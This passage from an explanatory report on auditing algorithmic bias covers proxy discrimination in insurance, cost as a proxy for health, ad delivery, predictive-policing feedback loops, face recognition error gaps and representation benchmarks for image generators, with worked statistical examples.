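Insurance researchers have tried to put a number on each route. Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination*, start from the formula that produced the 56% in the lending example. With two groups, a model that can't see the group in effect predicts

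$$h(x)\,m_1(x)+\big(1-h(x)\big)\,m_0(x)$$

where *x* is the person's inputs, *h*(*x*) is the chance that someone with those inputs belongs to group 1, and *m*₁(*x*) and *m*₀(*x*) are the predictions a model would make if it knew the group. Changing an input can move the prediction in two ways. It can change *m*₁ and *m*₀, which is the direct effect, or it can change *h*, which is the proxy effect. For a small change in one input *xᵢ*,

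$$\text{proxy effect}=\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_i}\times\big(m_1(x)-m_0(x)\big)$$

The proxy effect is zero if the input does not help predict the group, or if the group makes no difference once the other inputs are known.

The drivers example shows how this works for a yes-or-no input. Men make up 25% of the drivers who don't play football and 67% of those who do. Multiplying that 42-point rise by the 20-point difference between men's and women's ratings gives 8.3 points, which is footballers' entire advantage. The share of men is also 42 points higher among drivers with a licence than among those without. But men and women with the same licence status get the same ratings, so the proxy effect is zero and licence holders' entire 60-point advantage is direct.

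Abootalebi and colleagues applied the measure to two insurance datasets, with gender as the protected characteristic. In a set of car insurance policies, women's expected claims were about 33% lower than those of otherwise similar men. Age was the input most closely linked to gender, but the link was weak, and age's proxy effect on prices was small compared with its direct effect. When they made the link about ten times as strong, the proxy effects also grew about tenfold but stayed smaller than the direct effects.

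The other dataset covered about 172,600 policies with 11 rating factors, whose meanings the insurer had concealed. The researchers took 1,000 customers and changed one factor at a time. The typical change had a direct effect on predicted claim frequency equal to 9.6% of the average, and an effect through gender equal to 0.24%. For one category, the two effects were opposite. Customers in it made fewer claims, but they were more likely to be women, who made slightly more claims than otherwise similar men.

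A finding that proxy effects are small can help an insurer satisfy a regulator. But the finding depends on how well the models estimate *h*, *m*₁ and *m*₀, which again requires data on group membership. In the car insurance example, the researchers estimated *h* from age alone for simplicity, so they didn't measure what a combination of inputs might reveal.

A direct effect also isn't necessarily justified. If managers favour footballers of both sexes, the measure counts that preference as a direct effect of football. Neither this measure nor the test that controls for the group checks the target itself.

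### Cost as a stand-in for health

A search for proxy inputs can miss bias in the target, as it would have in the hospital system that Obermeyer and colleagues examined in 2019. The system's developers had left race out of the inputs, and its cost forecasts were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. Past spending predicts future spending within each group, so the search would have found little wrong with the inputs. The problem was using cost as the target, because Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses.

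To find a proxy target, an auditor needs a second measure that is closer to the system's purpose, and uses it to compare groups at the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients' chronic conditions and signs of severity such as blood pressure. They estimated that Black patients made up 17.7% of those the system enrolled automatically, and would have made up 46.5% if it had enrolled people so that Black and white patients at the threshold were equally sick.

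They then trained new models on the same kind of data, again without race, and changed only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when a model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

The system's developer repeated the main analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Working with the researchers, the company tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Even with the new target, patients with poor access to care may look healthier than they are, because a condition appears in the records only if a doctor has diagnosed it.

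These results describe one product as it was in the 2010s. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services extended its nondiscrimination rules to AI tools that support decisions about patient care. According to Swisher, the department declined to address proxy discrimination explicitly.

### Who sees an advertisement

Advertising platforms choose who sees an ad partly by predicting who will respond to it. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through Optimization*, tested whether this produces unequal audiences even when the advertiser wants everyone to see the ad. They bought job and housing ads on Facebook, giving each set the same budget and target audience and changing only the content.

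In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for advertisements for lumber jobs, 85% female for those for supermarket cashiers, and 75% Black for those for taxi companies. The Black share of the audience for housing advertisements ranged from about 51% to over 72%. Facebook didn't report users' race, so the researchers used North Carolina voter records to build target audiences with Black and white voters from different areas, then inferred race from where the advertisements appeared.

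In one experiment, researchers made stereotypically male and female pictures almost completely transparent, so that people saw a blank image but software could still detect the picture. Facebook delivered these advertisements about as unequally as the ones with visible pictures. Users couldn't have been reacting to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's own analysis of the images must have shaped the audience.

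The unequal delivery is therefore well established for those advertisements in 2019. But the researchers couldn't see which user data the system relied on, so they couldn't test whether it was using proxies for race or sex, or had learned something else about people's interests.

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Facebook's parent company, Meta, over housing advertisements and settled the same day, so no court ruled on the claims. Meta paid a $115,054 penalty, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act. It agreed to retire a tool that helped advertisers find people similar to their existing customers, and to build a system that would reduce differences between the people eligible to see a housing advertisement and those who saw it.

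The two sides agreed on targets in January 2023. By the end of that year, the difference had to be no more than 10% for 91.7% of housing advertisements when measured by sex, and for 81% when measured by estimated race. The agreement provided for court oversight until June 2026. The targets apply to the audience, not the inputs, so Meta could meet them without anyone determining which data had acted as proxies.

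### The State Farm lawsuit

A lawsuit against State Farm alleges the use of proxies in handling insurance claims, but the allegations remain unproven. Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Illinois, sued the company in December 2022 after what she described as repeated delays in handling her hail damage claim. Her lawyers relied on a survey of more than 800 State Farm customers in six Midwestern states. The suit alleges that State Farm was 39% more likely to ask Black homeowners for additional information (NPR Illinois, 2022). State Farm responded that the suit didn't reflect its values.

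A survey like this can show a difference in treatment, but not its cause. The complaint in *Huskey v. State Farm Fire and Casualty Company* attributes the difference to algorithms that separate suspicious or complicated claims from simple ones, and alleges that they rely on proxies for race, including biometric data. It makes this claim "on information and belief", meaning the plaintiffs believe it but don't know it first-hand.

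In September 2023 a judge let part of the case go ahead, finding that the plaintiffs had "plausibly" alleged a connection between State Farm's policy and the racial disparities, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Farm Must Face Race Discrimination Suit Over Algorithms* (2023). At that stage a court asks whether the allegations would amount to a case if they were true, so the judge did not decide whether State Farm discriminated or used proxies.

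The court record in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company* shows that the plaintiffs were far from being able to test for proxies. In February 2024 a judge noted that neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew whether the tools the plaintiffs described existed, and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure". He ordered the two sides to identify the tools first and left statistical data on customers' claims for a later phase. In January 2025 the court rejected the plaintiffs' request to force State Farm to hand over more evidence, and in February 2026 the two sides were still gathering evidence.

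## Testing whether a system's decisions distort its future data

A model may pass an audit of its inputs and target and still have a problem a year later if a feedback loop has distorted the system's data.

### A loop made of accurate records

Two districts each have one crime a day. Past records show 101 crimes in the first and 100 in the second. Every morning, software sends the only police patrol to the district with more records, where the officers record that day's crime. Nobody records anything in the other district. After 100 days the records show 201 crimes in the first district and 100 in the second, although both had the same amount of crime over that period.

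Every record is accurate. The software predicted crime in the first district on 100 days, and the patrol found crime there on all 100, so an auditor who checks the forecasts against police records will find no errors. If most residents of the first district are Black and most residents of the second are white, the records now suggest twice as much crime in the Black district.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied a milder rule that sends the patrol to each district in proportion to its share of the records. They modelled it as an urn of coloured balls, one for each recorded incident. Each day someone draws a ball, notes the colour and puts it back. The colour decides which district the patrol visits, and if the officers find an incident there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. The chance that the next new ball belongs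 to district A is

$$\frac{n_A\lambda_A}{n_A\lambda_A+n_B\lambda_B}$$

where *n* is the number of balls a district already has and *λ* is the chance that a visit there finds an incident.

If crime is equal in the two districts, the two *λ*s cancel and each district gains new records in proportion to its old ones. A district's long-run share of patrols is then a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting counts. With 101 and 100 records, the first district's share will usually end up between 43% and 57%. With 2 and 1, it can end up almost anywhere, and it exceeds 90% about one time in five. If earlier over-policing left 600 records in the first district and 400 in the second, the first district's share stays close to 60%. Proportional patrols don't enlarge that imbalance on average, but they never correct it. Sending patrols to a random district each day would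 reveal that the crime rates are equal.

Even a slight difference in crime rates makes the result more extreme. If patrols find an incident on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other, all patrols eventually go to the second district, although it has only 52% of the crime.

This drift can take a very long time. By a rough calculation from the formula, if each district starts with 100 records, the second district's share reaches about 61% once there are 26,000 records. A single patrol with these success rates would need more than 600 years to make that many. The drift is much faster if the crime rates differ more. It is also much faster if the system discards old records, because new ones then keep their influence. Ensign and colleagues ran the urn with discarding for 1,000 simulated days, using estimates of drug use in two parts of Oakland, California. The busier area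 should have received 56.7% of patrols, but its share rose to 100%.

Reports from residents weaken the loop because they come in regardless of where officers patrol. If residents' reports and officers' discoveries carry equal weight in the 10% and 11% districts, the formula in the paper puts the 11% district's long-run share at about 54%, close to the correct 52%. This assumes residents report crime at the true rate in both districts.

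### Correcting for the chance of observation

Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that gives an incident less weight the more likely the police were to be there to see it. Suppose a patrol spends 900 of 1,000 days in district A and 100 in district B, and finds an incident on 10% of days in each. The records show 90 incidents in A and 10 in B. Dividing each count by the share of days the patrol spent in that district gives 90 ÷ 0.9 = 100 for A and 10 ÷ 0.1 = 100 for B, so the corrected counts are equal.

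Ensign and colleagues' version discards records instead of reweighting them. It drops 90% of the 90 incidents from A and 10% of the 10 from B, which leaves nine in each. An auditor can apply this filter to the data without access to the software. When the researchers applied it to PredPol, a commercial system that forecasts where crime will occur, the simulated forecasts fluctuated around the correct share. Without the filter, the forecasts varied widely between runs and didn't settle around that share.

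The correction doesn't work for the all-or-nothing rule in the opening example, because the second district had no chance of being patrolled and so has no incidents to reweight. The correction also assumes that officers find crime at the same rate per visit regardless of how the software labels an area. If they search harder in areas marked as high risk, the corrected figures for those areas will still be too high.

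### Oakland, Los Angeles and Baltimore

In the best-known study of a policing feedback loop, *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran a simulation that applied PredPol's published algorithm to Oakland's records of drug crime. As an independent benchmark, they estimated the number of drug users in each part of the city from a national health survey and census data. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, but two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas. The algorithm would have directed police to Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated rates of drug use were about equal.

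That result shows the algorithm reproducing an imbalance already in the records. To test for a feedback loop, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the number of crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent police, and fed the extra incidents back into it. The predicted crime rate in the targeted places then kept rising further above the rate elsewhere. Because the 20% was an assumption, the simulation shows what would happen if patrols found more crime, but not whether patrols actually find more.

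Critics objected that PredPol doesn't forecast drug crime. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, Lum replied that the study used drug crime because health surveys measure it independently of the police, and that the argument applies to any unevenly recorded crime. The study also assumed that people commit drug offences near where they live. The Markup (2021) notes that the study used no predictions that PredPol had delivered.

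A field trial in Los Angeles seemed to point the other way. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analysed arrests in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day officers received a map with 20 small boxes to patrol when they had time. A random choice decided whether the algorithm or a human analyst had drawn the map, and the officers didn't know which. Across the divisions as a whole, Black people made up 41% of the arrests in the three groups studied on both kinds of day. Inside the boxes, the totals were:

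| Arrests inside the boxes | Analysts' maps | Algorithm's maps |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 82 | 182 |
| Latino | 67 | 112 |
| White | 20 | 32 |
| Black share | 49% | 56% |

Arrests in the boxes nearly doubled under the algorithm, but so did reported crime, and arrests per reported crime did not rise overall. After allowing for differences between divisions, the change in the racial mix of arrests was not statistically significant (p = 0.40). The numbers are small, though. In the Southwest division, which had most of these arrests, the Black share rose from 70% to 76%, and a test on that division alone could reliably detect only a change of about 15 percentage points or more.

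Isaac's dissertation, *Human in the Loop* (2018), reanalysed the trial using arrests per 100,000 residents and found a significant rise in Black arrests inside the boxes. This is also weak evidence, because the tests appear to treat rates as counts, which gives a few arrests great weight in divisions with few Black residents. In Foothill, for example, Black arrests in the boxes rose from two to nine. Isaac's objection that a non-significant result doesn't establish equal treatment is stronger. Both sides had an interest in the answer, since Isaac had co-written the Oakland study and Brantingham and Mohler had helped to found PredPol.

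Neither analysis tests for a feedback loop. The algorithm used reported burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, so most of the arrests never entered its data. Because the two kinds of map alternated by day in the same divisions, any distortion that built up in the crime records would have affected both. A trial designed to detect a loop would assign each area to one method for months or years and keep the areas' data separate.

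A newer simulation suggests that the direction of a feedback loop can't be assumed. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore using real crime records. It compared PredPol with simpler hot-spot maps, based on the density of past crimes, in eight settings that varied the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents' reports counted. PredPol had the smallest average racial gap in police presence in five of the eight settings. But under PredPol, inequality between neighbourhoods grew over time in all eight, compared with six under hot-spot maps based on a month of data and three under maps based on a longer history.

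When the researchers gave PredPol only records of aggravated assault, police attention moved towards Black neighbourhoods. With records of all crimes, it moved towards white neighbourhoods in most settings. The simulation assumes that recorded crime is all the crime there was, that residents everywhere report 40% of it, and that patrols deter none, so it is a poor guide to what would happen in Baltimore. But it does show that an auditor can't assume a finding from one city or type of crime holds for another.

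### Outcomes that a lender never sees

A lender never finds out whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Ensign and colleagues point out that hiring tools get feedback only on people who were hired, and tools that predict reoffending get it only on prisoners who were released.

Errors that exclude people tend to last longer than errors that include them, because a system often collects no outcome data on the people it rejects. Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least an 80% predicted chance of repaying. Its model predicts 60% for a group of applicants from the south of a city, but 85% of them would repay. The lender rejects them all, so the next training set contains none of their loans and no evidence that the prediction was wrong. If the model had instead predicted 85% for people who repay 60% of the time, the lender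 would have approved them, seen the defaults and corrected the model.

The missing outcomes also undermine the audit, because the model may look accurate for every group when the people it misjudged are absent from the test data. Hiring tools like pymetrics, which learn from a client's current employees, carry a similar risk. The next model's examples of success may include people the tool recommended but can't include those it screened out.

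### When a fairness constraint changes the group it protects

Decisions also change the people they concern. A repaid loan improves the borrower's credit score and a default damages it, so approving more members of a group can leave the group better or worse off. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) analysed this effect one step ahead for three common decision rules. They found that fairness constraints don't in general improve a group's position over time, and can harm the group in cases where a lender that only maximised profit would not.

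A hypothetical group of 500 applicants shows how. Repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100. If *p* is the chance of repaying, a loan changes the score on average by

$$50p-100(1-p)=150p-100$$

which is positive only when *p* is above two-thirds. The group has 100 applicants with a 90% chance of repaying, 100 with 70%, 200 with 50% and 100 with 20%. Left alone, the lender approves only the first 100. A regulator then requires it to approve the same share of this group as of another, starting with the applicants most likely to repay.

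| Share approved | Loans | Change in the group's total score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (no constraint) | 100 | +3,500 |
| 40% | 200 | +4,000 |
| 60% | 300 | +1,500 |
| 80% | 400 | −1,000 |

A moderate constraint helps the group because the lender's cut-off was stricter than was best for the borrowers. A stronger one makes the lender give loans to people who will probably default. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) describes the same mechanism. Selection rates are equal in all three constrained cases, so an audit of selection rates can't distinguish them.

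Liu and colleagues also found that constraints do well in a wider range of cases when measurement error makes the lender's scores understate the group's chances of repaying. For example, if applicants rated at 50% really repay 70% of the time, lending to them raises their scores.

Later methods try to build these effects into the model. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that keeps the probability of returning a model with an unfair long-term impact below a limit the user sets. Such methods need data on what happened to people after earlier decisions, which many organisations don't keep.

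### Models trained on model output

Developers increasingly train generative models on text and images that other models produced, either deliberately or because such material is common online. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, followed the effects over many generations of models and found that both performance and fairness can decline, because each model is trained on the previous one's mistakes as if they were correct.

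Whether bias grows depends partly on how the model generates its output. Taori and Hashimoto, in *Data Feedback Loops*, link the degree of amplification closely to whether outputs behave like samples from the training data. Suppose 60% of the training stories about engineers feature a man. A model that reproduces this proportion passes on roughly the same proportion to its successor. But developers often lower a model's temperature, which makes likely outputs even more likely. Halving it from 1 to 0.5 squares the odds, so 60:40 becomes 36:16, or 69% men. If each new model trains only on the last one's stories and uses the same temperature, the share rises to 84% in the second model and 96% in the third. Mixing in human-written stories would slow the increase.

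A recent experiment suggests that ordinary quality checks can miss growing bias. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) repeatedly trained language models on synthetic text, using a collection of professional biographies. Gaps between demographic groups grew even as the models improved on perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. The effect was strongest when models trained repeatedly on their own output. Commercial developers filter and mix their data, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly this happens in commercial models.

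A related loop may be forming in recruitment. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found that language models prefer résumés they wrote to ones written by people, even after controlling for quality, and that the preference is stronger in larger models. This gives applicants a reason to use the same model as the employer, and future training data would then contain more résumés in that model's style. If some demographic groups use the model more than others, their shortlisting rates will differ. Suppose a tool shortlists 50% of model-written résumés and 40% of others. If 60% of men and 40% of women use the model, the tool shortlists 46% of men and 44% of women. This gap would grow if the model's preference became stronger.

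### People who pass a model's bias on

Employers often rely on human reviewers to catch a biased tool's mistakes, but this works only if the reviewers judge independently of the tool. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) found, in experiments with 1,401 participants, that interacting with biased AI systems made people's own judgements more biased. The effect was significantly larger than when people interacted with one another, partly because AI systems amplify the biases they learn and partly because of how people perceive them. Participants often didn't realise how much the system had influenced them.

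In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen résumés for 16 occupations with recommendations from a simulated AI, whose racial preferences the researchers controlled. With no recommendations, or neutral ones, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. With moderately biased recommendations, they favored whichever group the AI favored. When the bias was severe, they chose the AI's preferred candidates about 90% of the time.

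The study used AI-written résumés in a laboratory exercise, and recruiters filling a real vacancy might take more care. But human review of AI recommendations is common. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. If such an employer trains its next model on recruiters' choices, the new model learns the old one's preferences from what look like independent human judgements. Wilson and colleagues didn't test this. An auditor can check for it by having recruiters judge a sample of applications before they see any recommendation.

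### Four ways to test for a loop

Most of the evidence that feedback loops widen demographic gaps comes from mathematics and simulation. The studies of generative models and recruiters include controlled experiments, but these test only parts of a loop, outside normal use. The Los Angeles trial is the only field experiment discussed here, and it wasn't designed to detect a loop.

Field evidence is better for single links in a feedback loop. Isaac cites research on New York, where police changed their enforcement strategy and recorded arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003. Arrest records clearly can reflect police attention, but an auditor has to test how far a particular system then amplifies that effect.

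An auditor can test for a feedback loop by running the same comparison between groups each time the developers retrain the model. A gap that grows from four points to six and then nine is consistent with a loop, but the people being scored may also have changed. To distinguish these explanations, the auditor can score a fixed set of old cases with every version of the model, because any change in those scores comes from the model. The auditor can then retrain the latest version without the data that the system's own decisions produced, such as incidents found by patrols it directed. If the gap shrinks, those data are contributing to it.

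Computing costs are usually modest, but the organisation has to keep old models, group labels and notes on how each record was produced. The method is also slow, and people are harmed while the evidence accumulates. A short series can mislead. In some of Semsar and colleagues' simulations, the racial gap narrowed at first only because police attention was moving from one group's neighbourhoods to the other's.

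**Independent outcomes.** The auditor compares the system's data with a source that the system's decisions don't affect, as Lum and Isaac did with the health survey. This can reveal a distortion that began before the first audit. Good sources are expensive and often too coarse. The US crime victim survey, for instance, gives national estimates but can't show whether the police records for one neighbourhood are biased.

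Calls from residents are a better check than arrests, but they are imperfect because policing may also affect whether people report crime. Isaac cites a study of 26 American cities in which a 10% increase in police officers per head was associated with a 1.54% increase in the rate at which households reported thefts. In Milwaukee, emergency calls from minority neighbourhoods fell by about 22,200 after police officers beat Frank Jude.

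**Simulation.** An auditor can model the system and its surroundings together and simulate years of use without affecting anybody. *FairSense* (2025) does this for several kinds of system, including one that forecasts crime. Most of the effort goes into building a credible model of how people respond. Because results depend on guesses like Lum and Isaac's 20%, the auditor should vary each guess over a plausible range and report which ones create or remove the feedback loop. Simulation can show that a design is vulnerable, and it is most useful before an organisation starts using the system.

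The most direct test is to ignore the system's recommendation in a small, randomly chosen share of cases. If the police in the opening example had sent their patrol to a random district one day in ten, they would have visited the second district about five times in 100 days and found an incident each time.

The cost is easier to calculate in lending. Suppose the lender approves $5,000 loans for 200 randomly chosen applicants from the southern group. If 85% repay, the lender learns the true repayment rate to within about five percentage points and loses up to $150,000 to defaults, before counting interest from the borrowers who repay. If the model was right and only 60% repay, the defaults could cost $400,000. Defaulting also damages the borrowers' credit, and the lender has to wait until the loans fall due to see the results.

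The lender can reduce the risk by randomising only among applicants just below the cut-off, but it then learns nothing about those the model rated lowest. If it adds the randomly approved loans to its training data, it should weight them by the inverse of their chance of approval, as in the correction for patrols. Random decisions are much harder to defend where a mistake could endanger someone, as in releasing defendants or withholding medical care.

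## Measuring who is missing from data and from generated text and images

Many groups are scarce in a dataset before any system makes a decision, and a system's decisions can create more gaps, as when a lender rejects everyone from one district. Models tend to make more mistakes about people who resemble few of their training examples. Generative models can also show a group too rarely or only in a few roles. To test for these problems, an auditor counts the errors in each group and how often each group appears in the output, and in which roles.

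### How an average hides errors on a small group

Suppose a hospital tests dictation software on 1,000 patients, of whom 950 speak with the majority accent and 50 with another. The software gets an important word wrong for 19 of the 950 (2%) and 15 of the 50 (30%). Its overall accuracy is 96.6%, which may seem high enough for the hospital to buy it.

The average also gives the developer little reason to fix the worse problem. Removing all 19 errors in the large group would raise accuracy to 98.5%, while removing all 15 in the small group would raise it only to 98.1%. If the test had included just five patients with the second accent, it would have had a 17% chance of finding no errors among them.

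Buolamwini and Gebru drew wide attention to this problem in 2018 with *Gender Shades*, an audit of commercial software that labels faces as male or female. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026) recounts that the software was nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but had error rates above 30% on darker-skinned women. The companies named in the audit then updated their products and substantially reduced the gaps.

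### Face recognition and country of birth

Face recognition software compares two photographs to determine whether they show the same person. A false match (a false positive) can let an impostor through a border gate or make an innocent person a suspect. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests such software from developers around the world. In 2019 it reported that false match rates often differed between demographic groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. The rates of failing to match two photographs of the same person usually differed by a factor of less than three.

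Large gaps remain. *Face Recognition*, a NIST presentation from June (Grother, 2026), gives one algorithm's false match rates when it compares different men aged 20 to 35 born in the same country. The algorithm declares a match when a similarity score reaches a threshold that is the same for everyone.

| Country of birth | False match rate | False matches per million comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 24,000 | 42 |
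| India | 1 in 3,700 | 270 |
| Mexico | 1 in 2,600 | 385 |
| Vietnam | 1 in 1,600 | 625 |
| Ghana | 1 in 1,550 | 645 |

The rate for Ghanaian men is about 15 times the rate for Polish men. Other algorithms have different gaps, so a buyer needs the figures for the algorithm it plans to use.

Test results depend as much on how people are paired as on who is included. When the algorithm compared a Polish man with a Ghanaian man, it made a false match about once in a million comparisons or less. A test that pairs people at random from a worldwide pool therefore consists mostly of easy comparisons, and its average will look excellent. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page that compares many algorithms, reports rates for pairs of people of the same sex, age group and region of birth.

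Searches of a database magnify these errors. Suppose police search for a man who isn't in their database, which holds 1,000 men of his age group and country. If the software makes 1,000 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false match is

$$1-(1-\text{false match rate})^{1000}$$

This comes to about 4% for a Polish man and 48% for a Ghanaian man. NIST warns that some search algorithms don't work as a series of separate comparisons, so an auditor has to test those directly.

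Gaps like these can persist in software that is very accurate overall. Grother placed his own 2004 portrait among photographs of 12 million other people and searched for it with ten algorithms. They found it even when the search photograph showed him in shadow or in full profile.

Rare errors are also hard to measure. If an auditor makes *n* independent comparisons and finds no false match, the true rate could be as high as about 3/*n*. To show that a group's rate is below 1 in 24,000, the auditor would need about 72,000 independent comparisons with no false match. Photographs of 380 people supply that many pairs, but the pairs aren't independent, because each person appears in 379 of them.

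### When more data closes the gap

More training data helps when a lack of data caused the errors. NIST lists under-representation in training images as one possible cause of a group's false matches. It found higher false match rates for people from East Asia and Africa, but some algorithms developed in China had higher rates for people from Europe. If those developers trained on more East Asian faces, as seems likely, this is some evidence that under-representation causes false matches and that East Asian faces aren't inherently harder to tell apart.

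Missed matches often have a different cause. A camera may under-expose dark skin, over-expose fair skin, or photograph very tall and very short people at a bad angle. More training photographs can't fully restore detail the camera never recorded, so better lighting or an adjustable camera may help more. Some groups may also be harder to identify for physical reasons. Grother quotes Apple's warning that Face ID is more likely to confuse children under 13, whose distinctive features may not have fully developed.

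More data also does not correct a bad target. The hospital system that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would still have underestimated Black patients' needs with ten times as many Black patients in its data, because the costs in the added records would have been misleading in the same way.

Before paying for more data about a group, a developer can test whether it would help by retraining the model with a quarter, half and all of the group's existing examples. If the group's error rate falls from 30% to 22% and then 17%, more examples will probably help. If it stays near 30%, the developer should examine the labels, the sensors and the target variable instead.

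Demographic gaps can narrow as products improve. In May 2026, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported smaller disparities in the newest algorithms that estimate age from faces.

### Auditing the people a model generates

Suppose an auditor asks an image generator for 200 pictures of people in a certain profession, without mentioning sex, and 30 of them (15%) show women. To compare that share with a benchmark *b*, the auditor calculates

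$$z=\frac{\hat p-b}{\sqrt{b(1-b)/n}}$$

where *p̂* is the share of women in the pictures and *n* is the number of pictures. If women make up 40% of the profession, *z* is −0.25 ÷ 0.0346, or about −7.2, so chance is not a credible explanation. If they make up 20%, *z* is −0.05 ÷ 0.0283, or about −1.8, which isn't significant at the 5% level. The same pictures therefore show either a severe representation gap or no clear gap, depending on the benchmark.

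Two hundred pictures are also too few for the second case. If the model's long-run share is 15%, the auditor needs about 470 pictures for an 80% chance of detecting the shortfall from 20%. Each picture should come from a separate session, because a chatbot that has just drawn three men may be more likely to draw a woman next.

The wording of the prompt can matter more than the number of images. In January 2026, Balestrio tested two commercial generators with four prompts that most people would consider interchangeable, producing 400 images per prompt with each model. The table gives the share that software classified as men.

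| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

An auditor who tested only the word "someone" would conclude that OpenAI's model favours women. Pooling the two models' images would also be misleading, because 61.5% of them showed women, a mild imbalance that neither model had on its own. In both models' images, though, the software classified about 96% of people as white.

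### Errors in labelling depicted people

A generated person has no actual sex or race, so labels can describe only how the person appears to an observer. Most audits assign these labels with software trained on real photographs, usually with only two options for sex. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) checked one such program against hand labels for 50 images, using only one reviewer, and the labels matched on 48. That is reassuring, but with so few images the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 87% to 99%.

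Labelling errors can make the measured share of women too low or too high. If the software in the worked example labels a fifth of the depicted women as men but no men as women, the true share of women is nearly 19%, and most of the shortfall from a 20% benchmark disappears. If it mislabels 4% of each sex, the true share is only 12%, because some of the people it counted as women are men.

Some auditors measure skin tone instead of race. This avoids forcing faces into racial categories, but lighting and make-up can distort the measurements. Balestrio corrected the colours using the background of each picture and measured only skin, leaving out the eyes and lips. The people in Gemini's images had darker skin on average than those in GPT's. But nearly all the people in Gemini's images were women, whom the models often drew with blusher, which may explain part of the difference.

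Human judgement is a useful check on automated measures. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) collected people's ratings of bias in images from five generators and found that standard bias metrics only partly matched those ratings.

### Choosing a benchmark

The most common benchmark is the workforce. It suits anyone who wants pictures to show a job as it is, and governments publish the figures. But a prompt may not match any official category. Gupta and Brown point out that women are about 29% of American janitors and building cleaners but 89% of maids and housekeeping cleaners, so the right figure for "cleaner" depends on which job the word refers to. For "scientist" they used 48%, which combines physicists (about 20% women) with psychologists (about 75%). If 18 of 100 generated scientists are women, *z* is −6.0 against the combined figure and −0.5 against the figure for physicists.

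Matching the workforce also means reproducing whatever discrimination shaped it. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) warn that this can make inequality look natural, and cite research in which people who didn't see themselves in a profession were less likely to think it attainable. Their own data include a departure from reality that few people would want to correct. They asked four language models to invent workers and their salaries, and three of the models usually gave men and women the same salary. In the US figures they used, men typically earned $7,592 a year more than women in the same occupation.

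Equal shares avoid this objection and suit a careers leaflet meant to show every reader that the job is open to them. They work less well for race, because giving five groups 20% each would greatly overstate some and understate others. Equal shares can also hide the fact that a profession excludes people.

Using a group's share of the whole population as the benchmark is a compromise. It reflects the idea that a job is open to everyone, but doesn't require small groups to appear as often as large ones. The auditor must still choose which population to use, and if a product has users in many countries, there is a case for using the population of each user's country. Someone in Lagos who asks for a picture of a doctor probably doesn't expect results that reflect the American workforce. However, the system would have to know or guess where the user is, and local minorities would still rarely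 appear in the results.

The purpose of the output should determine the benchmark. A company that uses invented customers to test a product needs them to resemble its real customers, while a publisher illustrating a children's book may reasonably prefer equal shares of each demographic group. A general-purpose generator serves both uses, so an auditor can report the gap from each benchmark and say which one the developer claims to meet.

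Benchmarks and labels must also use the same categories. Van der Linden and colleagues found white workers under-represented by 31 percentage points, but part of that gap comes from how the US government counts. Its figures also include Hispanic workers in a racial group, often white, whereas the models nearly always gave each worker a single label. If a job has 60 white workers who aren't Hispanic, 20 Hispanic workers who are also white, and 20 Black workers, the official figure is 80% white. A model that generates the same workforce but labels the Hispanic workers only as Hispanic will appear to under-represent white workers by 20 points.

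### Image generators across versions

Gupta and Brown made 8,000 images of 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of freely downloadable image generators. Men appeared in 76% of all the images and in 58% of those showing occupations that women have historically dominated. For example, women are 74% of the American teachers in the benchmark but only 17% of the teachers in the images from Stable Diffusion 2.1.

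Newer versions weren't steadily better. Women were underrepresented relative to the workforce by an average of 27 percentage points in version 1.5, 31 in SDXL and 20 in version 3 Medium. The share of white people rose slightly over the same period, from 57% to 62%.

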